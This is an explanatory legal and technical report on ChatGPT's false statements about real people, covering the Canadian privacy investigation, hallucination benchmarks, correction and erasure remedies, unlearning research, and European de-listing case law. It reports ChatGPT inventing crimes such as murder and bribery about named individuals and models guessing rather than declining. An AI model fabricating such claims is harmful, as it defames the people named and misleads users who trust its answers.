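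OpenAI told the offices that it displayed prominent warnings. The investigators found one permanent warning, in small grey type at the bottom of the page, below the box where users type: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Some answers included caveats, such as the date of the model's last update, but in some conversations these appeared only in the first few replies. Many answers cited no sources, so readers had no practical way to tell whether a statement about someone came from a website or had no source.

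OpenAI had no general figure for how often ChatGPT was wrong about people, and its only tests on the accuracy of personal information dealt with false criminal claims about certain individuals. It referred the offices to an outside study that put ChatGPT's hallucination rate at 3 per cent. That study measured how accurately chatbots summarised a document they had been given, and a model that does this well can still invent biographical details when asked about a person.

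The offices instead used OpenAI's own tests of general accuracy in nine areas, including history, science and code. GPT-4 scored between 70 and 80 per cent, and GPT-3.5 scored 19 percentage points lower on average. The offices concluded that between 20 and 50 per cent of answers were inaccurate, depending on the model and the subject.

OpenAI objected that the nine tests did not represent ChatGPT's overall accuracy or its accuracy about people. The first objection is fair. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report describes the tests as "adversarially-designed", meaning that they use questions chosen because the model was likely to get them wrong, so everyday questions probably produced fewer errors. The second objection helps the company less, because questions about obscure people could easily produce more errors than questions about history, and OpenAI hadn't measured how often they did. The offices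 faulted OpenAI for being unable to show that ChatGPT's answers about people were any better than the rest, though they did not claim to know the true error rate themselves.

The grounds for the finding are narrower than the headline figure suggests. OpenAI had not properly warned users, established how accurate its answers about people were, made it clear that users needed to check them, or provided the sources needed to do so. In theory, it could have fixed all of this without making any answer more accurate. The offices reasoned that a user needs much less accuracy for a wedding speech than for assessing a job application, and that users can judge whether an answer is good enough only if they know how reliable it is.

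The offices also criticised the use of social media and discussion forums as training data for a product that answers factual questions, because these sites are full of opinions about other people.

The four statutes differ, and so did the results:

| Law | When information about a person must be accurate | Finding on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA (federal) | Whenever an organisation uses it, as far as the purpose requires | Breach |
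| Alberta | Whenever an organisation collects, uses or discloses it, as far as is reasonable for its purposes | Breach |
| British Columbia | When the organisation is likely to use it for a decision affecting the person, or to disclose it to another organisation | Breach where either of these happened |
| Quebec | When someone uses it to make a decision about the person | No finding |

Quebec's statute requires accuracy only when information is used to make a decision, and the province's authority saw no evidence that ChatGPT had used inaccurate information to decide anything about anyone. The authority did not find that ChatGPT's answers were accurate, and it encouraged OpenAI to follow the joint recommendations on accuracy. If a Montreal landlord turned down a tenant because of an invented eviction, the duty of accuracy would presumably fall on the landlord, who made the decision. A rule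 of this kind does not protect people's reputations, so it would not help someone in Holmen's position unless a reader acted on the story.

### How often models are wrong about people

OpenAI has since started to publish figures, first from PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts, which the models had to answer without searching the web. Accuracy ranged from 15.5 per cent for gpt-oss-20b, a small model, to 70 per cent for GPT-4.5, and averaged 41 per cent across the models tested. The Canadian offices called this relatively low.

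These scores need careful reading because a model can miss a correct answer either by stating something false or by declining to answer, and only the false statement harms anyone. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025), its published report on the models' tests and risks, gives results for PersonQA. On that test, o3 answered 59 per cent of the questions correctly and the older o1 only 47 per cent, but o3 also had a hallucination rate of 33 per cent, about twice o1's 16 per cent. By the usual measure o3 was the better model, but it produced more false statements about people, as Kalai and colleagues would expect from a test that doesn't penalise guessing.

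For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to tests with open-ended questions, and ran them with and without web browsing. It reported these hallucination rates for the version called GPT-5 Thinking:

| Test | Example | With browsing | Without browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | What was the relationship between Edison and Tesla like? | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| LongFact, objects | Who is Xochitl Gomez? | 0.8% | 1.4% |
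| FActScore | Write a biography of Samuel Oboh | 1.0% | 3.7% |

According to OpenAI, GPT-5 Thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on these tests. The Canadian offices accepted that the figures appeared to support OpenAI's claim of progress. The 1.0 per cent error rate on FActScore is not comparable, though, with the 59 per cent of PersonQA questions that the average model failed to answer correctly, because the tests use different questions and different units. FActScore splits each biography into single statements and checks each one, so its error rate is a share of statements, not of biographies.

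FActScore also tests models on notable people. Xochitl Gomez is an actor and Samuel Oboh an architect, and there is plenty of text about both for a model to learn from or a search engine to find. By Kalai and Vempala's argument, errors should be more common for people with almost no text about them, like the teacher or Holmen. The biography test shows the largest gap between the two columns, which suggests that searching helps most with facts about individuals, though only when there is information about them to find.

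All these figures are for models from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by the time the Canadian offices reported, but the offices did not test it.

Even a low error rate produces a lot of false statements at ChatGPT's scale. The European Commission counted 159 million monthly users when it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (Kitson, 2026, *Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act*). If one user in ten asked one question a month about a real person, and each answer contained ten checkable statements, ChatGPT would make 159 million × 1/10 × 10 = 159 million such statements about people every month. Both assumptions are guesses, and probably cautious ones.

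| | With browsing | Without browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of statements that are false | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Chance that an answer contains at least one false statement | 10% | 31% |
| False statements a month | 1.6 million | 5.9 million |
| Serious accusations, if one false statement in 1,000 is one | 1,600 | 5,900 |

The second row assumes that errors are independent, so the chance of an answer without errors is 0.99^10 with browsing and 0.963^10 without. In practice errors cluster, because a model that has invented a murder will also invent a trial and a sentence. Fewer answers would therefore contain errors, but those answers would contain more of them. As a rough check, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports that 4.8 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's responses to typical ChatGPT prompts, with browsing on, contained at least one major factual error. Those prompts covered every subject, not just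 people.

Most of these errors would be harmless, such as a wrong graduation year. The last row is the one that matters for the law, and it depends almost entirely on an invented fraction. A developer could measure the real fraction, which would be a much better guide to the risk to people like Holmen than an average over all errors.

### Whether truth is part of the purpose

OpenAI told the Canadian offices that it uses personal information to build models that produce relevant text by predicting the next word, and that the most likely word is sometimes not the most accurate one. If producing such text were the only purpose, a fluent but false biography would meet that purpose, and a duty of accuracy that depends on purpose would almost never apply.

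But predicting words is how the product works, and people use it for other things. OpenAI's policies let them use it to support decisions about jobs and finances if a human reviews the result, and to prepare legal or medical advice if a licensed professional is involved. The mechanism doesn't excuse the errors either. As Kalai and colleagues point out, any probability distribution over texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word predictions, and human speakers also produce one word at a time. OpenAI tests the accuracy of its models' biographies and publishes the improvement, which suggests that accuracy is part of what it sells. The Commission decided to treat ChatGPT as a search engine under a different statute, so that decision doesn't settle the purpose under the GDPR, but it weakens the argument that the purpose is only to predict words.

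The ICO accepts that how much accuracy the law requires depends on a model's purpose. According to its call for evidence, a tool that helps game designers invent storylines may attach made-up facts to real people, but a tool that summarises customers' complaints must be accurate about the customers. The more that people rely on a model for information, the more its developer must design and test it for accuracy. The ICO expects developers to prevent uses for which their models aren't accurate enough, for example through contracts or by monitoring what customers do.

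This works well for specialised tools but is harder to apply to ChatGPT, which can both write crime stories and answer factual questions. Several developers told the ICO that the businesses and consumers who use a model define its purpose and so bear most of the responsibility for accuracy. A respondent from the financial sector disagreed, and thought developers were still mainly accountable for the quality of the output even if they could not foresee every use. The ICO's consultation response, *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*, left its position largely unchanged and called for clear communication between everyone involved, but did not specify who is in breach when communication fails. The question is easier for ChatGPT than the developers suggest, because OpenAI both builds the model and offers it to the public.

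The purpose is usually clear from the prompt. Someone who asks who Arve Hjalmar Holmen is wants facts, while someone who asks for a crime story set in Trondheim does not. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 analysis by Jansen and Per Meyerdierks, uses a similar distinction to decide what counts as personal data, arguing that a hallucination's status depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. The distinction seems to belong under accuracy instead, because a comic sketch about a finance minister is still information about the minister, but its purpose does not require it to be true.

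Fiction can still cause harm. If a pupil asks for a realistic news report in which the teacher goes to prison, the pupil knows it is invented, but classmates who receive it may not. Representatives of the creative industries similarly warned the ICO that a "creative" purpose could excuse misrepresenting real people. The accuracy rule gives the teacher little protection, because the model did what the user asked. The teacher would do better to argue that the company had no legitimate interest in producing a fake news report about a private person.

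### Whether a warning is enough

A company that tells users not to trust its model's output can argue that it never presented that output as fact. OpenAI's warnings amount to roughly this argument. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, replied that a company cannot escape the law by announcing that it doesn't comply with it. Her reply assumes that the company broke the law, which is the point in dispute. A warning could in principle affect whether the company complied, because users who have been warned may not take the output as fact.

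The EDPB's taskforce on ChatGPT gave a better answer in May 2024, when it observed that users are likely to take ChatGPT's outputs as factually accurate, including those about individuals, "regardless of their actual accuracy", as quoted by Hummel and Varghese (2024) in *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*. OpenAI's warnings helped users avoid misunderstandings, but the taskforce found them "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. On this view, the purpose depends on what people do with the answers, regardless of any disclaimer. The law firm Ashurst reads the taskforce as asking for both clear information about the model's limited reliability and technical measures to prevent or correct false outputs.

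The taskforce was describing the common ground among national authorities whose investigations were still under way. Its claim about how users behave could stop being true if people learned to distrust chatbots, but some evidence supports it so far. The Canadian offices cite lawyers in British Columbia and the United States who relied on court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They also blame the authoritative tone of ChatGPT's answers and the way it mixes true statements with false ones.

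A more basic weakness of a general warning is that it does not identify which statements are false. If one statement in a hundred is wrong, a reader of the story about Holmen still has reason to be 99 per cent confident in each line. The warning also protects only the user, at best. A neighbour who hears the story second-hand never sees the warning, and Holmen suffers if the neighbour believes the story.

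Warnings also take little effort to add. One law firm told the ICO that if disclaimers alone were enough to comply, developers might do less to make their models accurate. Some developers objected to having to verify training data, saying that nobody can check whether all the personal data in a training set is true and that keeping only verified data would make models worse. The ICO accepted that such checks have limits, but replied that accurate training data can still reduce errors even though it can't stop hallucinations.

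More specific signals would be more useful than a general warning. The ICO suggested confidence scores to show users how reliable an answer is, but later said it had received little evidence on whether such measures work in practice. The Canadian offices recommended that ChatGPT link to a source for each piece of personal information and highlight any that has none. In Holmen's case, ChatGPT would have had to mark the murders, the trial and the sentence as unsupported, and there seems to be little reason for a chatbot to print claims it has marked that way.

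OpenAI did not commit to that. By the time of the report, ChatGPT could search the web and show its sources, but the offices noted that this feature was not always active and so did not fully address their concerns. The company's only new promise on accuracy was to link its updated help article, "Does ChatGPT tell the truth?", in a blog post for Canadians. The federal office treated the accuracy complaint as conditionally resolved on the basis of this promise, the search feature and the GPT-5 results.

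## Correcting and erasing what a model says, and the public's right to know

The duty of accuracy applies before anyone complains, but the GDPR also gives people rights they can use once a chatbot has produced a false statement about them. Article 15 lets them see the data a company holds about them, Article 16 lets them have errors corrected, and Article 17 lets them demand erasure on certain grounds, for example if the company had no lawful basis for using the data. The company normally has a month to respond. Canadian law gives people rights of access and correction but, with some exceptions in Quebec, no explicit right to erasure. People in Canada can achieve something similar by withdrawing their consent, because a company with no other legal reason to keep the information should then delete it.

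A bank can comply with a correction request by changing one field in a database. OpenAI has no such field to change, so it follows its own procedure. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial partners examined that procedure in their report on ChatGPT.

### From request to remedy

Suppose the schoolteacher discovers that ChatGPT's output includes a claim that she was convicted of theft. She writes to OpenAI through its privacy portal or by email, and the company asks for links to the conversations and details showing that the claim is wrong. If OpenAI can verify that the information relates to her, it checks whether the model produces the claim. It then chooses a remedy case by case, considering factors such as whether she is a public figure and whether other people share her name.

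Checking the model is hard because it can answer the same question differently each time. If ChatGPT mentions the theft in one answer out of fifty, there is an 82 per cent chance that it won't appear in any of ten attempts (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). A link to the original conversation proves that the statement appeared at least once, but the teacher may have heard about it from a parent who kept no link.

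Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT called a murderer, contacted OpenAI and received a template answer, according to noyb's complaint. The answer showed no sign of an individual assessment.

Before people ask for a correction, they may want to find out what information OpenAI has about them, which is even harder. Account holders can download their conversations, but the Canadian investigators found that some of the files were unreadable without technical skills. OpenAI has promised a more readable format. From its training data, OpenAI gives people only the information it can link to them alone, mainly through an email address or telephone number. Otherwise, it tells them only whether their name appears in the data.

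The company explained this by saying that the training data has no index of people, so each search needs custom engineering and a lot of computing power, and that the words next to a name may concern somebody else. The four offices accepted that these difficulties were real, but found that OpenAI had still done too little, given how much sensitive information it had collected from people, often without their knowledge.

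### What OpenAI can change

If the teacher's complaint succeeds, OpenAI may first try fine-tuning the model on correct answers. Of OpenAI's remedies, only this one changes the existing model. The fine-tuned model may answer "Who is she?" correctly and still produce the false answer when a user asks about thefts at local schools. The Canadian offices accepted that it may be almost impossible to guarantee that an error will never return.

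If fine-tuning fails, OpenAI adds her verified details, such as her name, to a blocklist. One filter checks users' prompts for these details and another checks the model's answers. The filters work whatever the weights contain, but they remove true statements along with false ones. They can also miss answers that identify her without using the listed details, for example as the Latin teacher at a named school.

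OpenAI can now block a single detail about a public figure and leave the rest available. ChatGPT could refuse to give a politician's disputed date of birth but still describe her voting record. This is much better than blocking her name, although the filter has to detect the same fact in different words, such as a false date of birth that reappears as a false age.

A newer measure steers the model towards searching the web when a prompt concerns someone who has asked for a correction. OpenAI told the offices that this effectively addresses the risk of inaccurate answers. It probably helps people who have accurate web pages about them, but a search for an obscure person may find nothing, or find someone else with the same name. Searching can also expose more about people. When the investigators put the same questions to GPT-4 with search and GPT-3.5 without it, GPT-4 disclosed more personal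 information.

Finally, OpenAI filters the person's verified details out of future training runs. This doesn't change the current model, and OpenAI keeps the raw, unfiltered data. Filtering could also make some errors more likely, because models tend to invent facts about people whom the training text barely mentions. A model that has seen nothing about the teacher has to decline to answer or guess. Filtering therefore works best for information she wants kept private, and less well for statements the model made up.

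### Taking a fact out of the weights

None of these measures deletes a fact from an existing model. OpenAI says it cannot yet do that, because training adjusts billions of weights repeatedly, and each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones. The effect of one document spreads across the model, and the company has no record of which documents changed which weights.

Researchers have been working on this problem, which they call machine unlearning. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies for AI, distinguishes two approaches. Exact unlearning usually depends on dividing up the training data beforehand. If a developer trains separate components on a hundred equal parts of the data, it can remove a document by retraining one component, which takes about 1 per cent of the computation needed to retrain them all. This is little help with a large language model already trained as a single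 network. Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model until it behaves roughly as if the document had never been in its training data. This takes less computation but doesn't guarantee that the information has gone.

One reason to doubt approximate unlearning is that compression can reverse it. To run a model on less memory, engineers often round each weight to the nearest of a few permitted values, which they call quantization. With evenly spaced values, the rounded weight is:

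Q(w) = Δ × Round(w/Δ)

Here w is the original weight and Δ is the gap between permitted values. If a weight rounds to the same value before and after unlearning, compression cancels the change.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that even a strong unlearning update to Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, changes each weight by only about 0.000001. A common 4-bit compression scheme rounds weights to values about 0.00084 apart, a gap about 840 times as large as the change. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, only about one in 840 will round to a different value than it would have before unlearning, and compression will undo the update to the rest.

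In that paper's tests, forgotten knowledge returned after compression for every erasure method that used gradients, the standard way of calculating how to adjust weights. The paper's measure of recovery rose by 0.06 to 0.07. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that compression restored 80 per cent or more of the forgotten knowledge in some cases, and that some returned even with milder 8-bit compression. The two papers measure recovery differently, so their figures are hard to compare, but both count against treating a successful test on the uncompressed model as proof of erasure.

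Both papers propose making larger changes. The method in *QUAIL* is designed to move weights by more than half the gap, so that they cross a rounding boundary. The method in *Forgetting That Sticks* concentrates the update on the weights most responsible for the unwanted fact. If an update covers |C| weights instead of all d, each change grows by a factor of √(d/|C|). A change of 0.000001 must grow by a factor of 420 to reach half the gap, so the update would have to be limited to about 8 billion ÷ 420² ≈ 45,000 weights, a tiny part of the model. The method also sets a minimum size for each change. Larger changes may damage other knowledge that depends on the same weights.

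Model editing, which overwrites one fact with another, sounds closer to what Article 16 requires. But if an engineer changes the teacher's year of birth, the model should also update her age and stop saying she was at university at twelve. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (September 2026) finds that knowledge editing still has significant limitations as a way to make models forget reliably, and it describes many unlearning methods as vulnerable to compression.

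OpenAI's claim that it can't reliably delete one person's data therefore looks broadly right for now. But the research is about information a model has learned, and nobody has found a source document for ChatGPT's false story that Holmen was a murderer. Engineers could make that story less likely to appear, but the model might then generate a different false accusation. It would help him more if the model didn't generate guesses about people who barely appear in its training data.

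### When two people share a name

A request can fail at the first step, proof of identity, before any of these remedies is considered. Suppose the teacher is called Sarah Jones, a thousand other women share her name, and one of them was convicted of theft. ChatGPT has wrongly attributed that conviction to the teacher.

The teacher can send OpenAI her passport, but that just proves she is called Sarah Jones. OpenAI also wants to know that the information relates only to her. A sentence in the training data such as "Sarah Jones admitted stealing £400" contains no email address or telephone number. It is about the other Sarah Jones, so the teacher could never prove that it is about her.

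The Canadian offices found that OpenAI will neither correct nor block information it cannot verify in this way, and that OpenAI gave them no evidence of how many requests fail for this reason. Article 11 of the GDPR lets a company refuse a request if it can show that it cannot identify the person making it, unless that person supplies further information that makes identification possible. The teacher can do so by providing the name of her school and a conversation in which a user asked about the Sarah Jones who teaches there, which together show clearly whom the answer was about.

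OpenAI's test makes sense for access to training data, where a mistake could reveal one woman's details to another, but much less sense for an answer, which the user has already connected to the teacher through the question. The federal office accepted the remaining gap in access partly because information that OpenAI cannot link to one individual may not be personal information at all. That reasoning doesn't apply to an answer about a teacher at a named school.

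If OpenAI accepts her request, it has to decide how much to block:

| What the filter blocks | Effect on the false claim | Effect on the other women |
|---|---|---|
| "Sarah Jones" | Stops it whenever her name appears | ChatGPT cannot write about any of them |
| "Sarah Jones" with any mention of theft | Stops it if the filter recognises theft in different words | Hides the real conviction, and any report of a Sarah Jones who was a victim of theft |
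| "Sarah Jones" with theft and the school | Stops it only if the school appears in the conversation | Almost none |

The third filter is the fairest to everyone else, but it fails when a parent asks about "Sarah Jones from Leeds". A better system would use a second model to infer from the whole conversation which Sarah Jones the user means. It would sometimes be wrong, but a list of forbidden words makes no distinction between the women.

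### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late 2024, users discovered a crude block on certain names in ChatGPT. When someone typed "David Mayer", it displayed an error message and ended the conversation. Willison (2024) listed five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), a filter outside the model caused this, and the names stopped the chat in any context.

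Some of the names had an obvious connection to complaints. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name* recounts that ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, had been arrested for bribery. Hood threatened to sue in 2023, and about a month later a reader of the technology blog Techdirt noticed that his name made the chatbot fail, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. ChatGPT had also falsely accused Turley, an American law professor, of sexual misconduct. Scorza sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority. OpenAI did not explain how any of these names got on the list.

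David Mayer is the strangest case, because nobody outside OpenAI knew which David Mayer the filter was meant for. One candidate was a theatre historian who had died in 2023. He had suffered for years from being confused with a wanted militant who had used "David Mayer" as an alias. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT could write it again within a day, ZME Science reported. On 4 December, Cuthbertson (2024) found that other names were still blocked, in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

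These blocks had all the weaknesses of the first filter in the table. Anyone called Brian Hood could no longer use ChatGPT for a letter or CV containing his own name. The mayor had helped to expose the bribery, and a correction would have given him credit for that, but the block removed any mention of it along with the false claim.

The block also attracted attention, which most people want to avoid when they ask a company to remove something. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* found five threads about the name on a conspiracy theory forum. A filter that omitted the name and continued the answer would have been less conspicuous.

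Willison noted that the block affected only the consumer versions of ChatGPT, while OpenAI's API, through which other businesses use its models, was "entirely unaffected". A company using the API to screen job applicants could therefore have received the false claim about Hood that ChatGPT users could no longer see.

### Whether hiding an error corrects it

The Canadian offices found that OpenAI had failed to give people adequate rights of access, correction and deletion for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The federal and Quebec offices originally recommended that OpenAI untrain its models or show why it could not, but they later treated the complaint about these rights as conditionally resolved.

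The federal office gave several reasons for accepting the other measures. ChatGPT's answers do not come from a database of facts, so blocking "might indeed be the only viable alternative to correction". OpenAI had added the web search measure and the single-fact block, and its new tool for masking personal details before training should reduce the number of errors. PIPEDA also balances people's privacy against businesses' needs, and courts have told the office to apply it flexibly and pragmatically. The office expected OpenAI to keep looking for better solutions.

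This reasonably answers the technical problem, but it is weaker on identity, because the office mentioned no new measure for people who cannot prove that a statement relates to them. The office also relied largely on OpenAI's own account of how well the new measures work.

noyb disagrees with the whole approach. It argues that blocking a wrong date of birth, which was OpenAI's answer to its 2024 complaint, leaves the false data in the system, and that the GDPR "applies to internal data just as much as to shared data". On its view, Holmen can't be sure that the murder story is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model.

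The second part of that argument is right, because a controller doesn't comply with the duty of accuracy by merely blocking access to false data. But the argument assumes that the model stores false data. That is so if the weights contain the wrong date because the training text did, but if the model makes up the date each time it answers, there may be no stored error to correct.

A filter on prompts can stop the model before it generates anything about the person, while a filter on answers discards the false statement after the model has generated it. Generating personal data is processing, so noyb could argue that OpenAI still breaches the duty of accuracy each time this happens, even though no user sees the result. The harm would be slight, and an authority might consider the filter a reasonable step. The unfiltered API is a better example for noyb, because the error can still reach people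 there.

Retraining the whole model for every complaint would be disproportionate. noyb itself asked Norway's authority to order fine-tuning, which does not guarantee permanent removal. A more realistic standard would require a company to block the error at once in all its products, then address the cause when it trains the next model. OpenAI replaces its models often enough to make the second step meaningful. It has retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and told the Canadian offices that it did not build its current models from them.

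### What the public may still want to know

So far the disputed statements have been false. People also ask companies to remove statements that are true but old or embarrassing, or whose truth is in doubt. Other people may have good reasons to read these statements, so Article 17(3) of the GDPR rules out erasure where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information. Member states also write their own free-expression exemptions under Article 85, so the result can differ between countries. Article 16, on correction, has no exception like the one in Article 17(3), probably because replacing a false statement with a true one seldom deprives anyone of information.

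The EU's highest court has worked out most of the balance between correction or erasure and the public's right to know in cases about search engines. De-listing removes a page from the results of searches for a particular name, but the page stays online and other searches can still find it.

*GC and Others v CNIL* concerned four people whose requests to remove links from its search results Google had refused. One of them, BH, had been investigated over the financing of a political party. The courts had ended his case without a trial, but most of the linked articles dated from the start of the investigation and didn't mention the outcome. The CJEU's *The prohibition on processing certain categories of sensitive personal data* (2019), a press release on the judgment, describes the search engine's task as balancing the requester's rights against those of internet users who may be interested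 in the information. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a search engine handling a request about old criminal proceedings has to consider, among other things, the seriousness of the offence, the outcome, the time elapsed, the person's public role and the consequences of publication.

Even if the search engine may keep the links, it must order the results so that the overall picture reflects the current legal position, as 5RB's *(1) GC (2) AF (3) BH (4) ED v CNIL* explains. For BH, that would mean ranking a page about the end of the case above pages about its beginning.

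In the CJEU case *TU and RE v Google LLC* (2022), two people connected with a group of investment companies asked Google to de-list articles that criticised the group and, they said, contained false claims. Others had accused the website that published the articles of running negative stories and then offering to remove them for money. Google refused, partly because it could not tell whether the claims were false.

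The Court put the burden of proof on the person making the request, but made it fairly light. That person must supply "relevant and sufficient evidence" of "manifest inaccuracy" (judgment quoted in Panopticon, *Erasure requests*, 2022). The inaccuracy must affect more than a minor part of the content. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that search engine operator must de-reference information*, the person does not need a court decision as evidence, because the Court wanted to avoid an excessive burden. Google must check the request but need not investigate the facts or question the publisher (Ulgen, *Case C-460/20, TU, RE v. Google LLC (C.J.E.U.)*, 2023). Google must add a warning to the results if someone tells it about pending court proceedings over the content.

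The public's interest in reading the content no longer counts once a person has proved that a significant part of it is false. The Court held that the right to inform and be informed does not include a right to spread or access such information.

### The Canadian balance

Canada later reached a similar position, which the courts have not yet confirmed. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation and recommendations concerning Google search engine service’s compliance with its obligations* (2025) deals with a complainant whom police had once charged with failing to disclose their HIV status to a sexual partner. Prosecutors soon stopped the case, but most of the articles Google listed under the complainant's name did not mention that. A landlord who had apparently read about the charge punched the complainant, who fell down a flight of stairs.

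The Office found no breach of the accuracy rule. Google had to make sure that its own titles and short excerpts matched the pages they linked to, and they did. Google was not responsible for the accuracy of the articles.

Showing the articles in a search for the complainant's name breached the appropriate-purpose rule in subsection 5(3). The Office asked whether this caused significant harm and whether that harm outweighed the public interest. It considered whether the person was a public figure, whether they were an adult at the time, and whether a criminal charge had led to a conviction. It also considered whether the information concerned their work or private life, whether it was accurate and current, whether linking it to their name helped a public debate, and how much time had passed. People can debate how criminal law should treat HIV without knowing this complainant's name, so the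 public interest in linking the articles to it was small.

The Office used this test to balance privacy against freedom of expression, which the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects for readers as well as publishers. Google refused to de-list the articles and said the courts should define any right to be forgotten (Canadian Lawyer, *Canadians can de-list some information from search engine results*). Sookman (2025), in *Canada right to be forgotten and search engines*, thought the decision broadly brought PIPEDA into line with European law, but criticised parts of the Commissioner's interpretation. In August 2026 the Commissioner asked the Federal Court to order the de-listing (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Notice of application filed with Federal Court*, 2026).

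The federal, British Columbia and Alberta privacy offices took the same approach to Charter values in their ChatGPT report. But they applied those values when deciding whether OpenAI's purposes were appropriate, and did not work out how to balance them when a person makes a request about something ChatGPT has written.

### Who counts as a public figure

OpenAI itself decides, at least at first, whether to remove information about a person. It told the Canadian offices that it may refuse if the person is a public figure. It judges this by the person's prominence online, which usually means whether they have a Wikipedia page. It is particularly likely to refuse if the information is part of their public "persona", for example because they have often spoken about it. The offices said they did not have enough evidence to judge whether this process was effective or appropriate.

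OpenAI's test of whether a person has a Wikipedia page is easy to apply, but it measures fame, while the European and Canadian tests depend on a person's role in public life. A murder victim's mother may have a page only because of the murder, and the test could make it too hard for her to have information removed although she never sought a public role. A local councillor who awards building contracts may have no page, so the test could make removal too easy for her even though voters have a strong interest in her record.

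The test also takes too little account of what the information is about. A minister's medical records are usually private, even though her votes are public business. The single-fact block allows the two to be treated differently, and OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse to give private details even about well-known people. It also promised the Canadian offices that it would test a measure to make its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives, even when they are available online. These measures are closer to the courts' approach than deciding only whether someone is famous.

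### Whether search rules suit a chatbot

The rules for search engines assume that somebody else wrote the page. This is why Google need not investigate whether an article is true, and why the person complaining has to supply the evidence. The publisher may know more than Google, and the person can also complain to the publisher.

When a chatbot invents a conviction, the claim has no original publisher. Requiring the subject to prove that the claim is false can also be unfair. Holmen could show a certificate that he has no criminal record, but a teacher falsely accused of bullying a pupil has no equivalent document. Article 5(2) of the GDPR fits the situation better, because it requires the controller to be able to demonstrate compliance with the duty of accuracy. When someone disputes a damaging factual claim, the company should have to find a source for it or remove it.

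Companies might object that this would let politicians erase awkward truths, since models often produce true statements without a source. But ChatGPT can search the web, so if a minister did resign over a scandal, OpenAI should be able to find a reliable report in seconds and keep the statement, with a link. The chatbot would then be repeating somebody else's reporting, so the rule in *TU and RE* makes sense, and the minister would have to show that the report is manifestly wrong.

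The Canadian distinction between excerpts and articles leads to a similar result. Google is responsible for the few lines it displays, and a chatbot company displays the whole answer. OpenAI is not necessarily responsible for a newspaper's mistake when ChatGPT summarises the article faithfully, but it is responsible if ChatGPT adds a conviction that the article doesn't mention. The Canadian offices similarly observed that search engines helped users find existing information, while ChatGPT could create new content.

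The chatbot's role as a writer could also help OpenAI claim PIPEDA's journalistic exemption. Canada's Federal Court held in 2021 that Google's search engine did not qualify, partly because it does not create or control content as journalists do. But OpenAI would struggle to show that journalism is the chatbot's only purpose, as the exemption requires, because the chatbot also writes software and wedding speeches.

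Some of the search rules transfer well to chatbots. The duty to present a current overall picture is easier for a chatbot to meet than for a search engine, because a chatbot can put the charge and the acquittal in the same sentence. Few users who ask a chatbot about BH will look further to find out how the case ended. A specific note that someone disputes a claim in court would also be more useful than a general warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

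The search cases also suggest that a remedy should be narrow. De-listing removes one page from the results for one name, and the page can still be found through other searches. Blocking a whole name in a chatbot is like returning no search results for everyone who shares it. The closest chatbot equivalent to de-listing is blocking one claim about one identifiable person, which OpenAI told the Canadian offices it can now do for public figures. It did not say that it offers this to private individuals like the teacher, who without it would have to choose between a false statement and no mention at all.

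## What authorities have ordered, and what came of it

When an authority finds that a company broke the law, the effect on what the company's model generates depends on what the authority can order, whether the company complies, and whether anyone checks.

### What the authorities can do

Article 58 of the GDPR gives every national data protection authority in the EU the same powers. An authority can warn or reprimand a company, or order it to correct data, erase data, or bring its processing into line with the law by a set date. It can also restrict the processing temporarily or permanently, or ban it.

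Authorities can impose fines as well as, or instead of, these orders. The maximum fine is 10 million euros or 2 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for failings such as not carrying out a required impact assessment. It rises to 20 million euros or 4 per cent, again whichever is higher, for breaching the basic principles, processing data without a lawful basis or ignoring an authority's order. The UK's authority has similar powers.

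Canada's federal commissioner can investigate and publish findings but can only recommend changes. The authorities in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta can issue binding orders, and Quebec's can also impose financial penalties. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, if a company rejects a federal recommendation, the commissioner has to ask the Federal Court for an order within a year of the report. The Office used nearly all of that year in the Google de-listing case. For its Grok report, the year ends in June 2027.

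### Italy's temporary bans

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an urgent order restricting OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy. The bug prompted the inquiry, but the order also cited ChatGPT's false statements about people and the lack of age checks and of a legal basis for training. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

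On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the restriction if OpenAI met nine conditions, most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that ended the case, gives an unusually full account of what followed. These were the main conditions:

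| What the Garante demanded | What OpenAI did | How the Garante later judged it |
|---|---|---|
| A notice telling users and non-users how OpenAI trains on their data | Published one and linked to it from the home, login and registration pages | Reduced the fine because of it |
| A way to have false outputs about oneself corrected, or one's data deleted if correction was technically impossible | Offered a form for objections and deletion, and said it was still researching correction | Found the accuracy problem far from resolved |
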